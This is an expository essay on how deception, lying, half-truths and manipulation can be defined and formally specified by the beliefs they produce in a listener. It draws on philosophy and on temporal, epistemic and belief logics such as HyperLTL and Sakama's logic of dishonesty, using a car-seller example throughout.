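# Defining and prohibiting deception and manipulation by the beliefs they produce in others

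## Why a rule against deception is a rule about another mind

Deception, in the usual philosophical sense, is causing someone else to have a false belief, and on most accounts doing so intentionally. Laws against fraud and misleading advertising forbid some forms of it, and so do the rules that companies write for their AI systems. Philosophers have tried for centuries to define it exactly, and more recently logicians and computer scientists have tried to write a definition precise enough to check. All of them face the difficulty that whether an act deceives depends partly on what another person comes to believe.

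A car seller tells a buyer, "It passed its inspection last month." This is true, but the seller knows that the inspection covered only the brakes and that the engine is failing. A buyer who does not know what the inspection covered concludes that the car is sound. A mechanic who hears the same sentence, and knows what the inspectors looked at, concludes that the brakes work and asks about the engine. The seller treated both listeners the same way but deceived only the buyer, because only the buyer formed a false belief.

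*Editors' Review and Introduction* (2020), an overview of research on lying by van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge, describes the pattern behind the example. The speaker believes a statement p and says it. The speaker also believes that another statement q is false, and that the listener takes p to imply q. Here p is "the car passed its inspection" and q is "the car is sound". The buyer, not the mechanic, infers q from p.

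This is why a list of forbidden sentences would not work. If the list includes "it passed its inspection," the seller can no longer tell the mechanic something true and useful. He can still give the buyer the same false belief by leaving the certificate on the dashboard and saying nothing. The list could forbid the sentence only when the listener doesn't know what the inspection covered, but the rule would then depend on what the listener knows.

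The speaker is the agent whose conduct the rule governs, whether or not it uses words. The listener is the agent whose beliefs or choices that conduct affects. A belief, for now, is anything the listener takes to be true. It is false if it doesn't match the facts, whatever the speaker thinks they are. Someone who thinks the capital of Estonia is Riga has a false belief, which is different from being ignorant and having no belief about what the capital is.

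### Lying and deceiving

James Mahon reviews the competing definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not have any effect on that person. If Sophie knows she got homework today but tells Nicole she didn't, hoping Nicole will believe her, Sophie has lied even if Nicole doesn't.

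Unlike "lie", "deceive" is what Gilbert Ryle called an achievement verb, or success verb, like "win". A speaker has not deceived a listener until the listener has the false belief. So someone can lie without deceiving anyone, and can also deceive without lying. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false and wants his guards to believe it. By bad luck the comrade is there, and the guards find him. The prisoner lied but did not deceive the guards about where the man was.

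The car seller, by contrast, says something he believes is true so that the buyer will infer something the seller believes is false. This is a half-truth (philosophers also call it a palter), and when it works, it deceives without a lie. Even a complete truth can deceive a listener who is suspicious enough. In an old joke that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, Pavel tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because he thinks Pavel is really going to Pinsk and said so only to make him think Minsk. If Trofim had suspected a lie but not seen through this plan, he would have believed that Pavel was going to Minsk. If that was what Pavel intended, he would have deceived Trofim by telling the truth.

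Some writers use the word "lie" broadly enough to cover all this. Sissela Bok's definition, "any intentionally deceptive message that is stated", would make the car seller a liar. The narrower sense is more useful for writing rules, because it separates a fact about the speaker from a fact about the listener. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) notes that whether a communication is sincere depends only on the speaker's belief and intention, not on its effect, and contrasts this with deception. An investigator who knew everything about the seller's mind could tell whether he had lied, but would have to ask the buyer to find out whether the seller had deceived anyone.

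Suppose the seller takes the mechanic for an ordinary customer and tries the inspection line on him, but the mechanic isn't fooled. On a strict reading, the seller hasn't broken a rule against deception, despite behaving just as badly as before. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to forbid attempts as well.

### Causing a false belief, keeping one alive, failing to correct one

Planting a new false belief is only one way to leave somebody in error. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in a 1977 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows closely, sorted the possibilities by what changes in the listener and by whether the speaker brings the change about or merely allows it. They called these deception by commission and by omission. Applied to the car sale, their scheme looks like this:

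| What happens to the buyer | The seller causes it | The seller allows it |
|---|---|---|
| She gains a false belief | He mentions the inspection, and she concludes that the engine is sound | She misreads the certificate as covering the engine, and he watches in silence |
| She keeps a false belief | A rattle makes her doubt the engine, and he mentions the inspection to reassure her | She remarks that the engine is obviously fine, and he says nothing |
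| She loses a true belief | She has noticed oil under the car, and he chats until she forgets it | A phone call drives the oil from her mind, and he does not remind her |
| She never gains a true belief | He hides the garage's report on the engine | He does not mention the report |

For Chisholm and Feehan, a speaker causes a listener to keep a false belief if the listener would have given it up but for what the speaker did. Most philosophers who discuss this case accept it as deception. It is more doubtful whether a listener who only loses a true belief, or fails to gain one, has been deceived. Chisholm and Feehan call these cases negative deception. Mahon replies that they leave a person ignorant, which is different from being mistaken. Chisholm and Feehan concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth "deception".

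It is harder to decide when silence counts as deception. *The morality of deception* defends a principled distinction between lying or misleading and merely not revealing what one knows, but allows that silence does deceive in some contexts. For van Ditmarsch and colleagues, those are contexts in which the listener can expect a response. If the rules of a card game oblige the holder of the Queen of Hearts to say so when asked, a player who holds it and keeps quiet deceives the other players. Everyday conversation has no such rule, so a seller who doesn't correct a buyer's remark that "the engine is obviously fine" can argue that nobody asked him anything. That isn't a good argument, but a rule that rejects it creates a duty to correct false beliefs, and someone then has to set the limits of that duty, since nobody corrects every false belief they overhear.

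Manipulation can work without producing any false beliefs. Suppose a car seller truthfully tells a buyer that another customer is coming at four, keeps her talking until her last bus has gone, and lets her small son sit behind the wheel. She buys the car, though she believes nothing false. Manipulation is, roughly, influence on someone's choices that is hidden or bypasses their reasoning, though philosophers dispute the definition. Patricia Greenspan identifies two main approaches to it, one based on violating autonomy and the other on violating trust, and thinks they support each other. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that a person can even manipulate someone into a false belief without deceiving them, because deceiving them means convincing them of it.

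### What makes it wrong

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the seller's conduct, and the answer affects which cases a drafter should write a rule to cover.

One answer locates the harm in the false belief itself. In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* (2019), Fehige and Wessels start from the theory that a person's welfare consists in the fulfilment of her desires, and that a desire goes unfulfilled if what she wants is not the case, even if she never finds out. On most matters, most people want not to have false beliefs, and want this for its own sake. A false belief is therefore part of a harm as well as a possible cause of later ones. On this account, the buyer is worse off in one respect from the moment she believes the car is sound, even if she sells it at a profit a week later and never hears about the engine. The argument depends on this theory of welfare,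 which Fehige and Wessels openly assume. Someone who thinks that nothing can harm a person unless it enters her experience will reject that theory.

On a Kantian view, deception is wrong because it bypasses the listener's agency. Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, tests this view on lies told for the listener's own good, since malicious lies are wrong in too many other ways to be instructive. Those who judge acts by their consequences usually object to benevolent lies because they think people are the best judges of their own good. Korsgaard replies that if what is good for a person is an objective matter of fact, there ought to be experts on it, and the liar might be one. The Kantian objection holds even then, because the listener's life is hers and she has a right to decide what counts as good in it. So a seller who deceived the buyer in the honest belief that she needed a car, any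 car, to take up a new job would still have wronged her by settling the matter for her.

If deception is wrong only because it harms people or bypasses their agency, it is hard to see why a half-truth should be any better than a lie. Jennifer Saul argues that it is not, and advises anyone who really must mislead to "just go ahead and lie". As Barber (2019) reconstructs her argument in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, a moral difference would have to lie in the outcome, the motive or the method, but the outcome and motive are the same and the difference in method is trivial.

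Philosophers in the rival tradition think the method matters a great deal. Chisholm and Feehan, quoted in *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery*, hold that a person who asserts something gives the listener a right to expect that he believes it, and that lying is "essentially a breach of faith". Charles Fried compares lying to making a promise and breaking it at the same moment. In *Speech Matters*, Shiffrin argues that lying is prohibited because we need protected channels of reliable communication, and concludes that some lies are wrong even when told to a murderer at the door. On these views, the car seller did not commit the special wrong of lying, because he believed everything he asserted, though he may have committed another wrong.

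On the same views, a speaker can be at fault even when nobody is fooled. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated but tells a college dean that he did not. The student does not expect the dean to believe him, but says it because the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson counts this as a lie, since the student vouches for something he believes is false. Critics answer that the student cannot vouch for a claim to someone he thinks already knows it is false.

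The breach-of-trust account still involves the listener, but only through what the speaker thinks about her. The belief she ends up with makes no difference. On Chisholm and Feehan's definition, a speaker asserts something only if he thinks the circumstances justify the listener in taking him to be sincere. Carson objects that a notoriously dishonest person could then never lie to people who he knows distrust him.

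Barber agrees with Saul that the line between saying a thing and merely insinuating it makes no moral difference, but points out that method sometimes does, since asking for a neighbour's bicycle is not morally equivalent to taking it in the night. He proposes a category of dishonest speech that covers whatever a speaker expresses, explicitly or implicitly. A lie can then be wrong as an attempt to deceive, as dishonesty, or as both. If the buyer had just asked whether the engine was all right, "it passed its inspection" would plausibly express a yes, and the seller would be dishonest as well as deceptive.

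These views differ on half-truths that deceive and lies that fool nobody. A rule based only on the listener's beliefs prohibits the car seller's half-truth but permits the lie told by Carson's student. A rule against insincere assertion does the reverse, so anyone who thinks both men did wrong needs two rules.

### Four questions for every case

A rule against producing false beliefs also needs answers to four questions before anyone can apply it.

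1. Whose belief? Deception does not require an addressee. Two criminals who know that the FBI is tapping their telephone can deceive the agents by telling each other that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow. An advertisement with the inspection line in it reaches novices and mechanics together, so the rule needs a reference listener: the real, average or idealised person whose beliefs serve as its standard.

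2. What counts as believing? Suppose the buyer starts out 70 per cent sure that the engine is good. She thinks that cars with good engines always pass inspection and that cars with failing ones pass one time in five. On hearing that this car passed, she should become 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92 per cent, sure. The mechanic also starts at 70 per cent and stays there, since a check of the brakes passes good and bad engines alike. If believing means being at least 90 per cent sure, the seller has given the buyer a false belief. If it means 95 per cent, he has not. Fehige and Wessels count the strengthening of a false belief among the effects that deception can consist in, and on that reckoning no threshold is necessary.

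3. What link to the speaker's act? Causation alone seems too loose. If Andrew makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on his brain, he has not, on Mahon's account, deceived him. Nor has he if he gets Ben to read somebody else's book about them. If Andrew wrote the book to convince him, he has. Mahon's condition is that the speaker must bring about the evidence on which the listener forms or keeps the belief.

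4. What must the speaker believe or intend? Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan would allow that she deceived him, while many others would say that she only misled him. Michael, who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and it isn't. Carson counts that as deception even though Michael did not believe the bridge dangerous. Between the blunderer and the schemer stands a seller who mentions the inspection to everyone, knows that most buyers will draw the wrong conclusion, and doesn't much care whether they do.

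## Temporal logic with knowledge: what a single trace cannot show

Engineers who want to prove that a program never does something forbidden often write the prohibition in linear temporal logic, or LTL. An LTL formula describes a trace, which is the complete sequence of states in one run of a system, with the basic facts that are true in each state. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators that refer to later states. G p means p is true now and in every later state. F p means p is true now or in some later state. X p means p is true in the next state. p U q means q becomes true at some point and p stays true until then.

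Let s stand for "the seller says 'It passed its inspection'" and d for "the seller says what the inspection covered". G ¬s forbids the sentence. G (s → F d) allows it if the seller eventually says what the inspection covered. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) gives rules of the same shape for computers: a system must grant an operation only to users who have the right to it, and must eventually respond to every request. A program called a model checker can test whether a system obeys such a rule. It builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that break the rule, combines it with a model of the system, and searches for a trace that belongs to both. Any such trace is a counterexample, and if there is none, the system obeys the rule.

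G ¬s is another list of forbidden sentences, with only one entry. The disclosure rule is better, but it makes the seller explain what the inspection covered even to a mechanic who already knows, and it does not apply to a certificate left on the dashboard. Neither formula refers to the buyer. Including her requires a way to refer to what she knows.

### Knowledge as a comparison of traces

Logicians define knowledge by what an agent can rule out. An agent knows p at some moment if p is true at that moment on every trace that has looked the same to the agent so far. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties*, write the definition like this, for an agent A, a trace t and a moment i:

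t, i ⊨ K_A p if and only if t′, i ⊨ p for every trace t′ that looks the same to A as t from moment 0 to moment i.

This version assumes that the agent remembers everything it has observed and can count the steps, which logicians call synchronous perfect recall.

Suppose every car in town has good brakes. Some garages inspect the whole car, and others inspect only the brakes. The seller says "It passed" if the car passed and otherwise says nothing. Four traces are possible. The buyer hears only the seller. The mechanic also knows what the inspection covered.

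| Trace | Inspection covers | Engine | Seller says | Buyer cannot tell it from | Mechanic cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole car | good | "It passed" | 3, 4 | none |
| 2 | whole car | failing | nothing | none | none |
| 3 | brakes only | good | "It passed" | 1, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | brakes only | failing | "It passed" | 1, 3 | 3 |

The car sale is trace 4. When the buyer hears the sentence, she can rule out only trace 2. The engine is good on traces 1 and 3 and failing on trace 4, so she doesn't know whether the engine is good. The mechanic doesn't know either, because he cannot tell trace 4 from trace 3.

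On trace 1 the engine is good, but the buyer still doesn't know that, because trace 4 would have sounded the same. If a law obliged every garage to inspect the whole car, traces 3 and 4 would be impossible, and the buyer on trace 1 would know that the engine is good. Trace 1 itself would still have the same car, inspection and words. So nobody can tell from trace 1 alone whether the buyer knows, and no LTL formula about the recorded events can express it.

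The definition also assumes that the listener knows how the system works. On trace 2, the buyer can infer from the seller's silence that the car failed, but only because she knows that this seller always mentions a pass. She also needs the clock, because without it she could not distinguish a seller who has kept quiet from one who hasn't spoken yet.

### Hyperproperties

A requirement that someone can check on each trace separately is a trace property. The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the name "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a whole set of traces, which may compare one with another. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, then designed a language for such requirements, HyperLTL, by adding variables for traces to LTL. ∀π means "for every trace π" and ∃π means "for some trace π". If π ≈ π′ means that the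 buyer cannot tell π from π′, then "there is a trace on which the buyer knows p" becomes, in the form that Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Hyperproperties*, give it:

∃π. ∀π′. (π ≈ π′) → p(π′)

An older logic, CTL*, also has quantifiers over traces, but each new quantifier replaces the trace the formula referred to before, so no formula can relate two traces to each other.

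Clarkson and colleagues had computer security in mind. A program that copies a secret into its public output leaks the secret, but no single run shows this, since the output might have been the same whatever the secret was. One of their rules therefore compares runs in pairs: any two traces with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs. A similar formula gives the car seller a duty of disclosure:

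∀π. ∀π′. (failing(π) ∧ π ≈ π′) → failing(π′)

The formula requires that whenever the engine is failing, the buyer can tell by the end of the conversation. Traces 4 and 1 together break this rule. A certificate on the dashboard instead of a spoken sentence would also break it, because the formula refers to what the buyer can distinguish, not to what the seller says. This is an improvement over the list, but the rule is stricter than a prohibition of deception. Explaining what the inspection covered would not satisfy it, because the buyer, like the mechanic, would then be unable to tell trace 4 from trace 3.

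Published results on how much of the logic of knowledge these languages can express seem to contradict each other. Clarkson and colleagues prove that HyperLTL can express every formula of LTL with a knowledge operator. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) prove the same, for synchronous time, of HyperCTL*, a larger language that allows trace quantifiers anywhere in a formula. But Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, prove that HyperCTL* cannot express every such formula. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues also write that HyperLTL cannot express epistemic properties (properties about knowledge).

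The hard case is knowledge that arrives at an unspecified time, as in "sooner or later the buyer knows that the engine is failing". This requires a single moment at which the engine is failing in every trace that has looked the same to her so far. In HyperLTL the trace quantifiers come first, so each alternative trace could get a different moment. HyperCTL* can fix the moment first, but a quantifier placed after it ranges only over continuations of the current trace, which all share its past. The proofs that the translation works let a formula mention facts that don't occur in the model of the system. Nothing constrains such a fact, so choosing a trace also means choosing when the fact is true, and the formula can use this to mark the moment when the buyer learns. Bozzelli and colleagues themselves note that the translation works with these added facts. Both results are therefore correct,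 for two different readings of the same language. Later work gives the markers their own quantifiers and calls the resulting logic HyperQPTL.

Plain HyperLTL can express a rule about what someone knows by a definite point, such as the signing of the contract, but a rule about whether they eventually find out needs the markers or some other extension.

### Knowledge about knowledge

HyperLTL can also express knowledge about someone else's knowledge. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) includes a formula for one agent knowing that another does not know whether something is true. On trace 4, a seller who can see everything knows that the buyer doesn't know whether the engine is good, and a logic of knowledge can express little more than that about his guilt.

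A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A formula with a fixed number of trace variables cannot express this endless chain, so Beutner and colleagues add quantifiers over sets of traces to get a second-order logic, Hyper²LTL. The test for common knowledge of p starts with the actual trace, adds every trace that some member of the group cannot tell from one already in the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. If p is true on every trace in the set, p is common knowledge. For the buyer and the mechanic, the test starts with trace 1, the buyer's uncertainty adds traces 3 and 4, and the mechanic's adds nothing more. The seller says "It passed" on all three, so it is common knowledge between the buyer and the mechanic that he said it. It is not common knowledge that the engine is good, although the mechanic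 knows this on trace 1.

A drafter would do better to require that the buyer and seller have one or two levels of knowledge of a defect before they sign, rather than common knowledge of it. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses prove that the members of a practical distributed system cannot attain common knowledge, strictly defined.

### The cost of checking, and learning to comply

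Checking an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that adding knowledge makes checking much harder because the checker has to track the set of states the listener considers possible as well as the state the system is in. A system with 10 states has 1,024 such sets. If the rule also concerns what the seller knows about the buyer's knowledge, the checker may have to track sets of these sets, of which there are 2 to the power 1,024, a number with 309 digits. Each further level of knowledge adds another exponential, so in general no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the computation needed.

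*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) proves that checking can require exponential memory even without nesting. A formula with one agent and one knowledge operator is enough, if the part inside that operator can refer to the past.

Many useful prohibitions are simple. Clarkson and colleagues show that for a formula with only "for every trace" quantifiers, like the disclosure rule, the memory needed to check it grows only with the logarithm of the system's size. With one switch between "for every" and "for some", the memory needed becomes polynomial, and each further switch adds an exponential. Their 2014 prototype checked security rules on systems of up to ten states in about ten seconds, but did not scale to systems of up to a thousand.

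Checking second-order formulas is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde, 2026) shows that it becomes decidable on finite records, such as the logs that a monitoring tool keeps. If the log is a tree, where recordings that begin the same way share that beginning, the check needs only polynomial memory. For a restricted language that can still express common knowledge, it also needs only polynomial time. If the log also stores shared endings only once, it becomes more compact, but the check becomes exponentially harder.

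An auditor could apply such a method to a log of the seller's conversations, but the log contains only what happened, while the buyer's knowledge depends on what could have happened. Adding traces can remove knowledge of a plain fact about the car but never create it. The log therefore cannot prove that the buyer knew the state of the engine, but it can prove that she did not know if it contains two conversations that sounded alike even though the engines were in different states.

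Some researchers train systems to satisfy hyperproperties instead of checking for them afterwards. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) turns a HyperLTL formula into a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. In the paper's opening example, a firefighter and a medic move around a burning grid. For every path of the firefighter, there must be a path of the medic that enters no burning cell before the firefighter has put the fire out. The method replaces "there is a path" with a learned function that computes the medic's path from the firefighter's. It then scores the sampled paths by how close they come to satisfying the formula, rather than as true or false, and uses that score as the reward.

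Hsu and colleagues compared agents trained on the formula with agents using a "shield", a separate component that blocks unsafe moves. They used four maps where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. On the Pentagon map, the agents trained on the formula needed about 12 steps on average, compared with 75 for the shielded agents, but they averaged 0.53 collisions while the shielded agents had none. On two other maps, neither method produced collisions. Secrecy rules have the same "for every trace there is another" form, so the training method ought to extend to them, though none of the experiments involved what an agent knows. The Pentagon collisions are a reason for caution about using the method for prohibitions, since agents that learn a rule through a reward may still break it.

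### Why knowledge cannot be false

The knowledge operator is well suited to specifying secrecy. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues use it to specify the dining cryptographers puzzle, in which either one of three cryptographers or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has paid for their dinner. The cryptographers want to find out whether the NSA paid, without exposing a colleague who did. If the second or third cryptographer paid, the formula requires the first to know that one of those two paid, but not which one. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) uses the same operator to require that a system be explainable, which is close to the opposite of secrecy.

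What the operator cannot express is the thing a rule against deception is about. Every trace looks the same as itself. So if p is true on all the traces that look like the actual one, it is true on the actual one too, and whatever an agent knows is true. Suppose a drafter forbids the seller to let the buyer "know" that the engine is good when it is failing:

G ¬(K_buyer good ∧ ¬good)

No system can break this rule, so a model checker would pass the car seller and even the most blatant fraudster.

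On trace 4, neither the buyer nor the mechanic knows the state of the engine, but only the buyer has been deceived. A drafter could distinguish the two by forbidding the seller to mention the inspection to anyone who doesn't know what it covered. But that rule also forbids the sentence on trace 1, where the buyer's conclusion would be correct. It also covers only one sentence, so the drafter must again write a list, now with a condition on the listener's knowledge for each entry.

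To allow false beliefs, the logic must let the listener overlook the actual trace. Friedman and Halpern describe several ways to do this in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*. The simplest is a belief relation, which links each trace to the traces that the listener takes seriously, and these need not include the actual one. If the buyer assumes that inspections cover the whole car, the relation links trace 4 to trace 1 alone, so she wrongly believes that the engine is good. A weaker axiom, that nobody believes a contradiction, usually replaces the axiom that what is known is true.

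A second option is a plausibility order, which ranks the traces. The buyer ranks trace 1 above traces 3 and 4, and believes whatever is true on the highest-ranked traces that she hasn't ruled out. If someone tells her that the garage looked only at the brakes, she is left with traces 3 and 4. If she ranks these equally, she no longer has a belief about the engine either way. The order determines how she changes her mind, which a belief relation alone does not.

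Probabilities are more precise still. The buyer gives each trace a probability, and "It passed" eliminates trace 2, which raised her confidence in the engine from 70 to about 92 per cent in the earlier calculation. But suppose we say she believes anything she is at least 90 per cent sure of, and she is also 92 per cent sure of the gearbox, independently of the engine. Then she believes that the engine is good and that the gearbox is good, but not that both are, since the probability of both is only about 85 per cent. Friedman and Halpern restrict their plausibility measures so that this cannot happen.

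Logicians are still developing tools for belief in this sense. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) combines belief, preference and intention with time and gives a model-checking algorithm. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025) introduces a new kind of model for false beliefs but leaves agents who lie and deceive to future work.

### Adding a label for belief

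An engineer might object that this machinery is unnecessary because each state could simply carry a label b, meaning "the buyer believes that the engine is good", next to the label g for "the engine is good". The rule would then be G ¬(b ∧ ¬g), an ordinary LTL formula that any model checker can test one trace at a time.

This is right as a point about logic, because once the buyer's beliefs are part of the trace, a prohibition of false belief is a trace property. But somebody has to decide in which states b is true. If the label stood for knowledge, a program could compute it by tracking the set of states that the buyer considers possible, as *Runtime Verification* describes. The label's value on trace 1 would still depend on whether other garages inspect only the brakes, so computing it would require the comparison between traces that the formula no longer makes.

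With belief, even the complete set of traces doesn't determine the label, because two buyers who have heard the same words may rank the traces differently by plausibility. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, an agent's beliefs depend on how plausible it found each possible run at the outset. Even a system with only two states has uncountably many runs, so nobody can write such a ranking down run by run. It has to come from simplifying assumptions, such as that what happens next depends only on the current state. Together, these assumptions form a model of the listener. An engineer could instead ask the buyer what she believes, but her answer would determine the label for only one trace, and only after the seller had spoken.

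A mistake in the model of the listener can make the checker's verdict wrong. If the engineer treats the mechanic as the typical customer, b is false on trace 4, the formula holds, and the checker certifies "It passed its inspection" as safe to say to every buyer.

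## A logic of belief, intention and communication

A rule against deception needs a way to refer to what the seller thought and wanted, as well as what the buyer believes, because an honest mistake and a fraud can leave the buyer with the same false belief. Sakama and colleagues built a logic for this purpose, with symbols for what an agent believes, intends and communicates to someone else. They then wrote a formula for each of several kinds of dishonesty.

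### Worlds and arrows

The logic represents belief with possible worlds, each a complete way things could be. An agent's arrows lead from each world to the worlds that fit what the agent believes there, and they work like the belief relation between traces in the previous section. B_a p, read "a believes p", is true at a world if p is true at every world a's arrows lead to from there.

The car sale can be modelled with two worlds. In the actual world, the inspection covered only the brakes and the engine is failing. In the other world, the inspection covered the whole car and the engine is good. The buyer's arrows lead from both worlds to the second, so in the actual world she believes that the engine is good. The seller's arrows lead from each world back to itself, so in the actual world he believes that the engine is failing. He also believes that the buyer believes it is good, written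 B_s B_b good, because she believes this in the actual world, the only world his arrow from there leads to.

Belief obeys four axioms:

- An agent who believes p, and believes that p implies q, believes q.
- Nobody believes a contradiction.
- An agent who believes something believes that it believes it.
- An agent who doesn't believe something believes that it doesn't.

No axiom makes beliefs true, so the buyer can be wrong.

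I_a p means "a intends p", and C_ab p means "a communicates p to b". Each has its own arrows and obeys the first two axioms. Under further axioms connecting the operators, agents are never mistaken about what they intend or have communicated, and they never communicate anything by accident. Communication includes any way of informing someone, so leaving a certificate on the dashboard can count.

### Honest and dishonest acts

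With these operators, Sakama and colleagues define the following acts by a speaker a towards a listener b.

| Act | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sincere communication of p | C_ab p ∧ B_a p |
| Intentional sincere communication of p | C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p |
| Lie that p | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p |
| Lie about one's own belief in p | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b B_a p |
| Bullshit that p | C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p |
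| Withholding p | ¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a ¬B_b p |

There are two formulas for lying because of a case that Mahon describes. A crime boss discovers that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells him, "There are no informants in my organisation." The boss cannot intend the agent to believe this, since the agent knows it is false. The boss wants the agent to believe that the boss believes it, and so to think his cover is safe. The statement is a lie only on the second definition, where the intended false belief is about the speaker's own mind. Sakama and colleagues keep both definitions, following Mahon, who accepts either intention as sufficient. Philosophers have proposed many others, and *Logical Definitions of Lying* (Sakama, 2011) puts twelve of them into a similar logic.

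"Bullshit" is Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. For example, a financial consultant paid by the hour tells a client to buy stocks, with no idea whether that is the best strategy. He doesn't care whether the client believes that it is, as long as she thinks his advice rests on expertise. By contrast, a salesperson on commission who knows nothing about his products wants the customer to believe him when he calls one of them high quality. Sakama and colleagues call this intentional bullshit, and add I_a B_b p (a intends that b believe p) to the formula for bullshit.

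They also prove that nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs. By the last two axioms of belief, an agent always has a correct view of whether it believes something. So in this logic, a seller who says "I think the engine is fine" cannot be unsure whether he thinks so. Real sellers can be unsure, so the result depends on axioms that people don't always satisfy.

The half-truth has the longest formula, since it involves both the statement p ("the car passed its inspection") and the false conclusion q ("the car is sound"). Here it is for the car sale, with s for the seller and b for the buyer:

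| Part of the formula | In the car sale |
|---|---|
| C_sb p ∧ B_s p ∧ I_s B_b p | The seller says that the car passed, believes it, and wants the buyer to believe it |
| ¬B_s B_b q | He does not believe that she already thinks the car is sound |
| B_s B_b (p → q) | He believes that she takes a pass to mean that the car is sound |
| B_s ¬q | He believes that the car is not sound |
| ¬C_sb ¬q | He does not tell her so |
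| I_s B_b q | He wants her to think that it is sound |

If he says the same thing to someone he knows is a mechanic, the third line is false, because he doesn't expect a mechanic to conclude from a pass that the car is sound. The formula therefore distinguishes the two conversations without listing any forbidden words.

### A lie told for a purpose

People usually lie in order to get something. For this, Sakama and colleagues define a lie with an objective, and illustrate it with a salesperson a who wants a customer b to buy a product:

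1. I_a B_b buy. The salesperson intends the customer to believe "buy".
2. ¬B_a B_b buy. He doesn't believe that she believes it yet. If he did, he would have no reason to lie.
3. B_a B_b (high quality → buy). He believes that she will buy if the product is of high quality.
4. B_a ¬high quality. He believes that it isn't.
5. C_ab high quality. He tells her that it is.

The logic has no operator for choice, so the first line has to represent the purchase as a belief of the customer, roughly "I will buy this". This causes no problem here, but it means the logic cannot distinguish persuading someone that she will buy from getting her to buy.

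None of the five lines requires the salesperson to intend the customer to believe the lie itself. Sakama and colleagues leave this requirement out on purpose. For example, a woman who gets a sales call may say she has something on the stove when she doesn't. She doesn't much mind whether the caller believes this, as long as he believes she can't talk now.

### Three kinds of statement meant to be believed

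Suppose a speaker communicates p and intends the listener to believe it. Sakama and colleagues prove that the statement is then intentionally sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit:

(C_ab p ∧ I_a B_b p) ↔ (intentional sincere communication ∨ lie ∨ intentional bullshit)

The proof has three cases: the speaker believes p, believes ¬p, or believes neither. He cannot believe both, because nobody believes a contradiction. Each case gives one of the three acts, so every such statement belongs to exactly one of them.

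The theorem implies that if a rule bans lies and intentional bullshit, every statement it still permits that the speaker wants the listener to believe is sincere. The car seller's half-truth is sincere in this sense, because he believes that the car passed and wants the buyer to believe it too. A rule that demands sincerity would therefore not prohibit the half-truth, however well it was enforced.

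The theorem also doesn't apply to statements that the speaker doesn't want the listener to believe, such as the crime boss's. Carson's student makes another such statement when he denies cheating to a dean he doesn't expect to convince. Neither definition of a lie covers his denial, because he isn't trying to change the dean's mind about anything. Pavel, who truthfully says "Pinsk" so that Trofim will think Minsk, counts as sincere under the basic definition, and his statement is not a lie, bullshit or a half-truth.

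### Ranking dishonest acts

Sakama and colleagues rank lies as the worst of the four kinds of dishonesty, followed by bullshit, withholding information and half-truths. Under their maxims, an agent should never use one kind if a less bad kind would achieve the same objective.

They base this ranking on how far each act departs from what the speaker believes. A liar tries to make someone believe what he thinks is false, while a bullshitter doesn't know whether what he says is false. Someone who withholds information conveys nothing he disbelieves, and someone who tells a half-truth conveys something he believes. They suggest the ranking could also guide trust. A lawyer might present only the facts that favour her client but refuse to lie, so catching her in a half-truth is no reason to expect lies from her. But someone who has lied can be expected to bullshit, withhold information and tell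 half-truths too.

Other maxims concern quantity. If "high quality" is enough to sell the product, the salesperson shouldn't say "high quality and valuable". A bigger lie takes the customer's beliefs further from reality, which makes the lie more likely to be discovered. Half-truths have no matching maxim, because adding more truth leaves the listener knowing more.

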